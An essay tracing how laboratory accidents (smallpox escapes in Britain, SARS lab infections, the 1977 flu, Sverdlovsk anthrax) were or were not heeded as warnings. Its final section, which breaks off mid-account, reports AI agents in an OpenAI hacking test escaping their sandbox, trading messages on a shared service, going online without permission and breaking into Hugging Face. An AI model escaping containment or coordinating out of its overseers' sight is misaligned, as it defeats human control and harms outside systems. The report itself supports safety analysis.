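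The most common cause in the review is "procedural error", at 69% of infections. This category includes suspected and proven breaches of the rules, poor training and bad technique. The figure is high largely because of *Salmonella* Typhimurium, as Blacksell and colleagues attribute 150 of the 154 infections with that strain to procedural error. Among the remaining infections the share is about 41%, and needle injuries, spills and unknown causes make up much of the rest. In Canada in 2024, laboratories blamed human factors, such as lapses of concentration or cutting corners, in 62% of incidents, though they usually named more than one cause. A common mistake was to open a culture on an open bench instead of in a safety cabinet, without knowing that it contained a more dangerous pathogen.

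### Warnings or routine?

Some microbiologists did treat infections as warnings. The US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, were the centre of the American biological weapons programme. A later review of medical records found 423 infections in the programme between 1943 and 1969. Most laboratory infections had no known source, so Reitman and Wedum's group at Fort Detrick looked for one. They carried out ordinary laboratory tasks with easily identified microbes while devices around them collected microbes from the air, and then counted the colonies that grew.

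Nearly every task put some microbes into the air. When a tube broke in a centrifuge, the devices caught an average of four colonies if the liquid stayed in its cup, but 1,183 if it splashed the side of the machine. A blender produced 518 colonies with a loose cover and about nine with a screw cap. Reitman and Wedum had found particular faults that could explain hundreds of previously unexplained illnesses and that a laboratory could fix. They concluded that a technician's most important source of infection was "within 12 inches of his nose", and recommended ventilated cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups and devices for filling pipettes.

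The history of the pipette is less encouraging. Technicians used to fill these narrow tubes by sucking on them. In 1915 the German bacteriologist Karl Kisskalt collected 50 cases of typhoid among laboratory workers. Of the 23 cases whose cause he knew, 16 came from mouth pipetting. Reitman and Wedum recommended mechanical devices four decades later. Manheim and Lewis credit a 1973 conference with identifying the danger explicitly, and they cite a 1997 article in a biosafety journal whose title calls mouth pipetting "a threat more difficult to eradicate than small pox". The practice was still a concern more than 80 years after Kisskalt's paper, even though the warning was clear and the remedy was a cheap rubber bulb.

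Laboratories have also repeated accidents in more recent years. A laboratory at the University of New Mexico had an accident involving anthrax in 2003 and another accident the following year. At Texas A&M University in 2006, a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning a supposedly foolproof chamber for exposing animals to airborne germs. Exposures involving the same type of chamber occurred at two other universities that year. American health officials published their final account of the 38-state *Salmonella* outbreak in January 2012, and in 2013 students at a community college in Maine caught the same strain in a microbiology laboratory. Canada's annual reports list much the same causes every year.

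Some official language also suggests that people have become used to accidents. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary of 2024 refers to the "small number of reported incidents" in a year with 273 reports of releases. It also states that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since the programme began in 2003. This evidently excludes the University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009, presumably because his work fell outside the programme's rules.

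Still, the 945 Americans who received medical attention in 2024 did so because somebody had noticed an exposure, reported it and acted before anyone was ill. Some of them might otherwise have become infected, and no count includes prevented infections. A laboratory that routinely gives antibiotics after every spill may be taking the warning more seriously than one that holds an inquiry after its first death. But this kind of learning can be limited. Two years after the plague death at the University of Chicago, somebody in the same laboratory caught anthrax. Manheim and Lewis suggest that people there recognised it quickly partly because of the earlier death, but that experience had not prevented the new infection.

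Laboratories seem to have learned a good deal from the frequent infections about protecting their workers, but there is much less sign that anyone has used them to judge the chance of an outbreak. One reason is that most of the infections involve less dangerous pathogens. Regulators sort pathogens into four risk groups, with group 4 the most dangerous. Of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, 81% involved group 2, which includes *Salmonella*, and only three involved group 4. A laboratory director can easily regard a technician's food poisoning as unrelated to the risk of a pandemic.

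But the two can share a failure, which is that nobody notices the exposure. Five of the nine infected Canadians did not know they had been exposed until they fell ill, so nobody had given them preventive treatment or told them to stay away from other people. With *Salmonella* the usual result was a week or two of illness. Someone who unknowingly caught a contagious respiratory virus in the same way would have kept going home to their family until symptoms began.

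## What followed laboratory escapes: smallpox, SARS and the American incidents of 2014

Smallpox spread from British laboratories in this way. The virus passes from person to person, and its severe form, variola major, killed roughly three in ten unvaccinated people who caught it. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign to eradicate the disease, and the last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977. After that, laboratories were the most likely source of a new outbreak.

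### Birmingham, 1966

In February 1966 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school developed a fever and then a rash. A doctor thought the rash was a reaction to a drug, and the photographer soon went back to work. He had variola minor, a mild form of smallpox, and he passed it on at a folk-dance evening and in a pub. Many doctors mistook the later cases for chickenpox, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until late April. The outbreak infected 73 people, none of whom died.

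The photographer's studio was on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) found that the laboratory had been growing variola minor between 7 and 10 February. This was eight to eleven days before the photographer fell ill, within the 7 to 17 days that smallpox takes to appear. Shooter's team thought the laboratory was probably the source, but that twelve years later nobody could be sure.

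In 1966 an American observer noted that the anatomy department, where the photographer worked, was one floor above the virology department, and that nobody had investigated whether their ventilation systems were connected. Most people assumed that a traveller had brought smallpox from abroad, and the university held no formal inquiry. The head of virology worried that his laboratory might be responsible, so he asked two outside experts to look at its precautions, and both were satisfied with them.

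The assumption about travellers was reasonable, because smallpox was still common in much of the world. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the WHO campaign, points out that where the disease was still circulating, people could trace a case to a laboratory with any certainty only if the patient worked in one. An escape that infected somebody else would have looked like an ordinary case. The laboratories' apparently good record, which experts later cited as grounds for confidence, was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

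### London, 1973

The next escape was easier to trace. On 28 February 1973 a young assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, who normally worked with fungi, watched someone handle smallpox virus on an open bench. She fell ill eleven days later. Doctors suspected influenza, then glandular fever, then a drug rash. She spent about a week in a general hospital ward before a friend from work took samples from her skin and colleagues found the virus in them. Health officials traced many of her contacts but missed a couple who had visited the patient in the next bed. Both caught smallpox and died, and a nurse who had looked after them caught a mild case.

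The government appointed a committee under the barrister P. J. Cox, which found the laboratory old-fashioned, overcrowded and poorly equipped. But a leading smallpox researcher told the committee that other London medical schools worked in similar conditions. Researchers relied on vaccination and careful technique rather than physical barriers, so the same accident could have happened elsewhere.

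The minister responsible told Parliament that she accepted the committee's main recommendations in principle and was sending copies of its report to the authorities involved (Hansard, 1974). She understood that the University Grants Committee was sending copies to universities. But a working party on dangerous pathogens had still not delivered its final report by January 1975, when it was the subject of a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1975). The new Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which was to assess laboratories and advise the government, first met in November 1975, more than two and a half years after the outbreak. Laboratories took part voluntarily.

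### What Birmingham had been told

By 1978 the Birmingham laboratory had received a good deal of advice, which Shooter's team compared with what they found there:

| What the guidance asked for | Who asked | Birmingham in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer vaccination to everyone working in the same building | Cox committee | the university agreed in 1973, but the policy lapsed |
| Install an airlock, a shower and changing facilities | working party, 1975 | none; the Advisory Group had approved the laboratory without them |
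| Report significant changes in staff or work | Advisory Group, 1976 | the laboratory had reported none |
| Tell the Advisory Group about transfers of virus | working party and Advisory Group | nobody reported 22 strains that arrived in May 1978 |
| Meet new international standards for buildings and procedures | WHO, 1977 | the laboratory did not meet them and had no plans to |

The Advisory Group's inspector spent half a day at the laboratory in February 1976, saw no work with smallpox and did not compare the facilities with the safety code item by item. Nobody mentioned the 1966 outbreak. The inspector relied heavily on the reputation of Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge, who said that all smallpox work was limited to four named people under his supervision. The Advisory Group, on which Bedson also served, decided that the work could continue, partly on the grounds that smallpox had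 long been handled safely in worse conditions.

Bedson then became busy with teaching and running his department, and left the experiments to a doctoral student who was not one of the four. She told Shooter's team that he had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. The university's committee on dangerous organisms might have noticed this, but Bedson chaired it, and it had not met since February 1977.

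WHO was trying to reduce the number of laboratories that held smallpox virus, and Bedson had agreed to stop his work on it at the end of 1978. In April 1978 a WHO official wrote to him that the expected benefit of his work "far exceeds the minimal risk". WHO's inspectors visited on 4 May and had "considerable reservations", because neither the premises nor the working practices met WHO's recommendations. Bedson replied that the risks "must be minimal", citing the long history of laboratory work with smallpox. On 1 August WHO wrote again, passing on an inspector's view that the laboratory should come up to standard or give up smallpox as soon as possible.

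Bedson was on holiday and did not see that letter until 24 August. The same evening he examined samples from a hospital patient and found what looked like smallpox virus.

### Janet Parker

The patient was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who used the same studio and darkroom as the man who fell ill in 1966. She had last been vaccinated against smallpox in 1966. Her doctor's partner had thought her rash was probably a drug reaction, as doctors had in 1966 and 1973. Microbiology staff carried cards to warn their doctors that they worked near dangerous organisms, but the scheme did not cover Parker, who worked one floor up in anatomy. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Bedson died after an apparent suicide attempt. Health officials quarantined more than 300 people, and the disease spread no further.

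Shooter's team was certain that Parker had caught a strain from the laboratory. They thought the virus had most likely travelled up a service duct to a room where she often telephoned suppliers, though a colleague might have carried it to her. The university disputed much of the report, and magistrates dismissed a prosecution of the university without making their reasons public. The minister responsible published the report in July 1980, 19 months after Shooter delivered it, once there was no longer a legal obstacle. He wrote in a foreword that how Parker was infected remained unexplained.

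Shooter's criticisms of the laboratory's daily practice are therefore contested. The letters between Bedson and WHO are stronger evidence, because they wrote them before anyone knew Parker was ill. The letters show that WHO knew the laboratory was below standard and let the work continue, partly because the research was useful and partly because it was due to end soon. WHO did not tell the British government what its inspectors had found, and Bedson told the university only after Parker's diagnosis.

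The plan to stop may have made the laboratory more dangerous for a while. Shooter's team found that unsafe practices had developed as the laboratory prepared larger quantities of virus, and that the work peaked in the summer of 1978, when researchers were hurrying to examine the 22 new strains before the deadline. The team believed that one of those strains infected Parker. Similarly, a worker at Los Alamos died in 1958 while the laboratory there was waiting for safer equipment.

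### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO had more success in reducing the number of laboratories. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, at least 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975, and 18 in 1977. The number fell to 13 by the end of 1978, seven by the end of 1979 and two by the end of 1983, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Most of the fall came before Parker's death, as laboratories gave up a virus they no longer needed. But her death and Bedson's strongly affected the directors of laboratories that still held the virus, and five of the eight remaining European laboratories disposed of their stocks within about a year.

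This remedy did not depend on researchers becoming more careful, because a laboratory that has no smallpox virus cannot release any. Parker's mother remains the last person known to have had smallpox.

The method depends on knowing where the virus is. Some virologists told WHO in good faith that they held none, and later found some in their freezers. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* warns that forgotten samples might remain elsewhere, but describes the danger as very small.

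### SARS in three cities

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 before quarantine measures stopped the epidemic that July. Over the next ten months, researchers caught it in laboratories in Singapore (biosafety level 3), Taipei (level 4) and Beijing (level 2). Level 4 is the most secure of the four levels.

The Singapore patient was a 27-year-old researcher who studied West Nile virus. In August 2003 he spent a day in a government laboratory that also handled SARS, and became ill a few days later. *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003) reported that poor procedures had allowed the SARS virus to contaminate West Nile samples. According to WHO, tests found both viruses in a research specimen, and the patient's virus closely matched the laboratory's strain. He recovered, and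 CIDRAP's *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says* reports no evidence that he infected anyone else.

The review panel finished within weeks and examined all four of Singapore's level 3 laboratories. According to TerraDaily, it criticised record-keeping and training, and recommended passing a national law on laboratory safety and destroying the virus stocks at the laboratory where the mistake occurred. But these recommendations applied only to Singapore. Walgate, in *Singapore SARS case raises concerns*, reported that a WHO expert had called for a global system to keep laboratories up to standard. No such system was in place when the next researcher fell ill less than three months later.

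A laboratory worker at the National Defense University in Taipei caught SARS in December 2003 after cleaning up a spill without proper protection. He travelled to a conference in Singapore before his symptoms began, but nobody else caught the disease. Better training might have helped him, but the work could not have been moved to a more secure laboratory because his was already level 4, the most secure kind.

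On 18 December WHO published guidance that called for at least level 3 precautions when growing live SARS virus. The following spring, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS in a level 2 laboratory. Chinese investigators traced the infections to virus that staff believed they had inactivated. The guidance was sound, but staff had no reason to apply it to virus they thought was dead.

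This time the disease spread, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Manheim and Lewis cite two figures, six and 11, for the number of other people infected in the community.

People learned lessons from the SARS accidents faster than they had from British smallpox, but each new accident had a different immediate cause. In both Singapore and Beijing, researchers did not know that they were handling live SARS virus, and rules for working with a dangerous virus do little to protect people who don't know it is present. The accidents, or at least reports of them, did stop. Manheim and Lewis describe a review of published laboratory infections that counted six SARS infections up to 2004, and an update to 2015 that added none. Laboratories may have become safer, or fewer may have worked with the virus after the epidemic ended.

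### Three American incidents in 2014

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that one of its laboratories had mistaken live anthrax bacteria for dead ones and sent them to other laboratories. Dozens of employees might have inhaled the bacteria. A laboratory in Beijing had made the same kind of mistake ten years earlier.

In July 2014 the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to a poultry laboratory. H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. Staff had known about the contamination for about six weeks before senior officials learned of it.

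Also that July, a scientist found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room used by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington. The official count of laboratories with smallpox virus had therefore been too low for three decades. According to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, outside reviewers found that neither agency had a policy making one person fully responsible for the space and its contents.

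Nobody was infected in any of these incidents, but the government still acted within months, which is unusual when there have been only near misses. The CDC stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories while it reviewed their procedures. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, those likely to make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

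There is a good argument that the pause was misdirected. The three incidents involved bacteria that nobody had made sure were dead, a contaminated sample and a neglected storeroom. None involved an experiment to make a virus more dangerous, so stopping gain-of-function research would not have prevented them. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it was dead. The pause did not cover that work, and the shipments had continued despite the CDC's own anthrax accident.

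Supporters of the pause could reply that it was never meant to prevent those mistakes. Scientists had been arguing about gain-of-function research since 2011, when two teams made H5N1 spread between ferrets. The incidents of 2014 showed that even leading government laboratories sometimes lose track of what they are handling, which makes it riskier to create a virus that could start a pandemic. On this view, the pause would reduce the harm an accident could do, even if accidents remained just as common.

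That defence is persuasive, since reducing the number of smallpox laboratories worked in a similar way. But it justifies the pause only as an addition to better handling and storage. No one can tell whether the pause prevented an outbreak, because we do not know what the stopped experiments would have produced.

### From a pause to a ban

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, brought renewed pressure for tighter rules. In 2024 the government announced a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities and other institutions had already prepared for the policy when President Trump ordered officials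 on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days.

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In September 2025, Reason (2025) had quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor and saw no practical reason for the delay.

The new policy bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, according to a US health department summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026). It also creates an independent body to review potentially dangerous projects. The director of the NIH called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the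 possible consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Officials will also convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Even some scientists who want tighter regulation think the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, reports his view and that of Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert who believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*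 (Martonicz, 2026) reports that other specialists worry the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The critics can cite Huxiu's report that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The government says it does not intend to impede basic research. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, which will strongly affect how many harmless projects the ban stops.

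## Hidden or disputed causes: the 1977 influenza and Sverdlovsk

Investigators traced the SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 to laboratories within weeks or months, so other laboratories had a chance to learn from them. The causes of two larger events in the late 1970s stayed hidden or disputed for much longer. In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to infect people again, and researchers still disagree about how it came back. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet military site killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed bad meat for years.

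### A virus from about 1950

In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It was an H1N1 virus, like the one that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States. Researchers in other countries also began developing H1N1 vaccines, but the swine virus never spread beyond the base.

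Chinese laboratories isolated a different H1N1 virus the following year, in May 1977. The Soviet Union reported it towards the end of the year, and it spread worldwide as the "Russian flu". It was mild and mostly infected people under about 26. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days.

The microbiologist Peter Palese found out why older people had escaped. His team cut the virus's genetic material into pieces and separated them by size and electrical charge, which gives each strain its own pattern of spots. The pattern almost exactly matched those of human H1N1 viruses from around 1950. Those viruses had died out by 1957, but people who had caught them were still immune. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) later compared one of the virus's surface proteins with older samples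 and found that it differed from strains collected between 1948 and 1951 in only four of its 566 amino acids.

Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so a strain that had circulated unnoticed since 1950 would have changed far more than the 1977 virus had. According to *Summary of a Meeting on the Origin of Pandemic Influenza Viruses*, which describes a 1982 conference in Beijing, genetic studies showed that the virus had almost certainly not reproduced for 27 years. The obvious explanation was that it had been stored in a laboratory freezer.

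Some researchers looked for a natural source of frozen virus instead. After finding similar strains in meltwater, one team suggested in 2006 that migratory birds had brought the virus from Siberian lakes. Two years later, critics showed that those strains had come from a laboratory, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

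An outbreak of a different disease gives a better reason for caution, because it shows that an old-looking virus is strong evidence of storage in a freezer but not proof. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators suspected an escape. They began to reconsider when closely related viruses reappeared between 2000 and 2003, apparently in the wild, after evolving about ten times more slowly than usual. Rozo and Gronvall still think a natural origin is unlikely for the 1977 influenza, because researchers know so much about how influenza evolves.

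### How it got out

WHO asked influenza laboratories in China and the Soviet Union whether they were responsible for the 1977 outbreak. The laboratories replied that they had never kept H1N1 viruses or had not worked with them for a long time. Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* reports that WHO ruled out a laboratory leak in January 1978 and suggested the following year that the virus might have come from chickens. The laboratories' replies were weak evidence against a leak, since a laboratory that had released the virus would have had good reason to say the same.

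Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is the most likely source of the 1977 influenza. Live influenza vaccines contain weakened virus, which can regain its strength. Soviet researchers tested such vaccines on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and a factory in Odessa was mass-producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many but not all of the 1977 samples could not reproduce at higher temperatures, a trait that usually results from laboratory work on vaccines.

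The most direct evidence is a remark by Chi-Ming Chu, the leading Chinese influenza expert. Palese wrote in 2004 that Chu had told him the virus came from vaccine trials in the Far East, in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. The account is second-hand, but Chu was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to invent it.

*How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'* (Burke, 2024) argues that the Fort Dix outbreak led researchers in China to thaw an old H1N1 strain for vaccine work, and that the strain then escaped. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) concludes that fear of a pandemic caused a real one. If they are right, people recognised the Fort Dix outbreak as a warning and acted on it quickly, but their response did more harm than the outbreak.

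The dates make this possible but leave very little time to thaw a virus, grow it and organise a trial. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) uses genetic differences between samples to estimate that the virus had been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it. Burke puts the first infections in April or May 1976, only weeks after Ford's announcement, though the estimate could easily be off by a few months.

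A year of unnoticed spread would also make it hard to tell where the virus came from. Burke places its return in or near Tientsin, one of the places where Chinese laboratories first found it, but it could have travelled a long way before they found it. Rozo and Gronvall argue that nearly simultaneous detection in three parts of north-east China counts against a single laboratory accident. That argument is much weaker if the virus had already had a year to spread between them.

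*Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977* (2024) scores the evidence with a standard checklist and gives an unnatural origin 37 points out of 60. It calls this a 62% probability, but a checklist score is not a probability. The genetic match alone seems to justify much more than 62% confidence in a human source, while the evidence for any particular laboratory or trial justifies less.

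People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what the episode teaches. Rozo and Gronvall wrote during the American pause on gain-of-function research, when opponents of the research were citing 1977 as a laboratory accident. They argued that a failed vaccine trial would have little relevance to such research, and that probably no laboratory accident had ever caused a global epidemic. Furmanski replied in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* that by their own account the virus had come from a microbiology laboratory and nobody had meant to release it. Furmanski has the stronger argument about escapes in general. But the difference between a failed trial and a laboratory accident matters for preventing a repeat, because better air filters would not stop researchers from deliberately infecting recruits.

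### Uncertain deaths and a missed lesson

Nobody knows how many people the 1977 virus killed. Pielke puts the number at 700,000. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, slightly less than for seasonal influenza. In a world of about 4.2 billion people, that rate means at most 210,000 deaths in a year. The two figures may count different things, as many influenza deaths are never recorded as such. Another influenza virus, H3N2, was circulating at the same time, and Dhawan and colleagues note that most of the excess deaths were among older people, whom the new virus mostly spared. Some of the deaths attributed to the 1977 virus may therefore have had another cause.

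In April 1976, before the 1977 virus appeared, WHO's advisers urged extreme caution in developing live vaccines from the Fort Dix swine virus, because the vaccine viruses might spread to people or animals with no immunity. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains that the advisers were responding to reports that researchers outside Western Europe planned to make such vaccines. The advice concerned the swine virus, so somebody working with an old human strain might not have thought that it applied.

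The 1977 epidemic seems to have led to little change in how laboratories handled old strains. WHO had ruled out a laboratory origin, so it had no reason to ask laboratories to change their practices. According to Dhawan and colleagues, Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese scientists during the Cold War. ThePrint's *Lab leak is the biggest suspect in 1977 flu pandemic* notes that the laboratory explanation took three decades to become widespread.

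An old influenza strain came back in 1977 and infected people all over the world. The lesson was that a stored influenza virus becomes more dangerous as more people are born who have never had it. Yet the CDC and WHO did not recommend stricter precautions for the 1957 pandemic virus until May 2005, 28 years later, after the near miss with the contaminated test kits.

### Sverdlovsk, April 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly affects livestock, and people usually catch it through the skin from infected animals, rarely by breathing in spores. The first victim fell ill on 4 April, and at least 14 people had died before bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on 11 April.

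Health teams in the city gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people considered eligible. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees. But the authorities blamed contaminated meat, so police also shot stray dogs and officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

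In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed 79 of the cases to eating bad meat and 17 to skin contact. The account was believable because local livestock had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues who took part in the meetings left thinking it was plausible but needed more evidence.

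Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues gathered the evidence after the Soviet Union collapsed. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and victims' families, read gravestones, and worked out where people had been during the first week of April 1979 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). Of the 66 patients whose whereabouts they could establish, 60 had worked or lived in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south-southeast from Compound 19. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

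Five men who lived and worked elsewhere began attending army reserve classes inside the strip on 2 April. The city's airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of April. Contaminated meat could not easily explain why the victims were lined up with the wind. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that Russian pathologists who had performed autopsies in 1979 had also published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

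### Counting the dead

Meselson and colleagues list 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk. They started from an official compensation list of 68 names, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man. Manheim and Lewis give a toll of more than 100. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand.

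The official list came from KGB records, so there is reason to distrust it, but it can be checked against hospital lists that the investigators found separately. Those lists named 48 people who had died, and 46 of them were on the official list. If the official list included the same share of all the deaths, the true total was about 71. Deaths missing from every source would raise that total. These are most likely to have occurred at Compound 19 itself, where about 5,000 people lived and the investigators did no interviews. A toll of 105 is possible if many soldiers or staff died in secret, but a toll of a thousand would have left many more graves and bereaved families.

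### What went wrong inside the compound

Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He said hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That figure seems too high, because about 1–2% of workers at a ceramics factory in the strip caught anthrax, and the same rate across all 1.2 million of the city's residents would give 12,000 to 24,000 cases. Even so, the wind's direction may have prevented a far worse disaster.

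Dhawan and colleagues report that staff had complained before the accident about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. If so, there was a clear precursor, but the complaints became public only long afterwards, and we do not know who received them or how specific they were. No earlier outbreak from Compound 19 is well documented. Elsewhere in the weapons programme, a smallpox test on an island in the Aral Sea apparently infected ten people in 1971 and killed three. This became widely known only in 2002, and the managers of Compound 19 may never have heard about it.

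### Thirteen years of denial

The secrecy probably caused deaths within days. According to Dhawan and colleagues, senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell the city. Of the 50 people who died and whose first symptoms have a recorded date, 39 fell ill at least a week after 2 April. Had doctors known where the spores had gone, they could have given antibiotics to people downwind before symptoms began.

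The denial also kept medical knowledge from doctors elsewhere. Before the study, researchers believed from very limited data that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to cause symptoms. In Sverdlovsk it usually took nine or ten days, and sometimes as long as six weeks. A doctor who relied on the old figure might have stopped preventive treatment much too soon. Soviet doctors had the dates of the cases in 1979, but the study was not published until 1994.

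In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". In 1979 he had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region. The admission included no explanation of what had failed, and the head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt about it. Two years later Meselson and colleagues still did not know what had caused the release. By contrast, engineers abroad eventually learned in detail what had caused even the secret Soviet criticality accidents. According to *anthrax in ussr* (2011), an online account, the Soviet weapons programme had continued unabated throughout the years of denial.

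It is hard to say whether candour would have prevented later accidents. Forty years after Sverdlovsk, waste gas from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou carried *Brucella* to people downwind. By then anyone could read about Sverdlovsk, so secrecy about it does not explain the Lanzhou accident.

### Who knew, and what they stood to lose

An accident can warn others only if they learn its cause, and the people who know it often have the most to lose by revealing it. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not explain the Sverdlovsk release without exposing a violation. If a laboratory or army restarted the extinct influenza in 1977, it could not have said so without admitting that it had infected much of the world. Manheim and Lewis write that most known incidents become known only in retrospect, often because someone else reveals them. Rules requiring AI developers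 to disclose incidents have to overcome the same reluctance.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. WHO's advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported hypothesis, but they say they cannot rule out a laboratory accident because they have not received all the information they requested.

Governments usually report livestock diseases faster than human ones. Dhawan and colleagues note that countries must report certain animal outbreaks within 24 hours and risk trade bans if they delay, whereas late reports of human outbreaks carry no tangible penalty. When foot-and-mouth disease appeared on an English farm in August 2007, investigators identified a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere. They traced it to the nearby Pirbright site, where a research institute and a vaccine company both used it, and found a damaged waste pipe between the two. People at the site had long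 known about the damaged drains but had not repaired them. The institute and the company blamed each other, and nobody has settled which of them released the virus.

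## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the signs before it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, announced it the next day and published a dated technical report five weeks later. We therefore know far more about what people noticed beforehand than we do for the 1977 influenza or Sverdlovsk, although nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which missed the signs.

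The models were working as agents, which use software tools and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

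### Signs from April to July

The trouble began in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent was working on a spreadsheet that required files from the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had set this impossible task by mistake. The agent tried to break out, failed, and left a stray file on an internal service that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. Agents that found such notes began leaving their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using what others had posted.

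Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had been going online without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone there noticing any earlier sign at the time it appeared.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the shared service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on its research network. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

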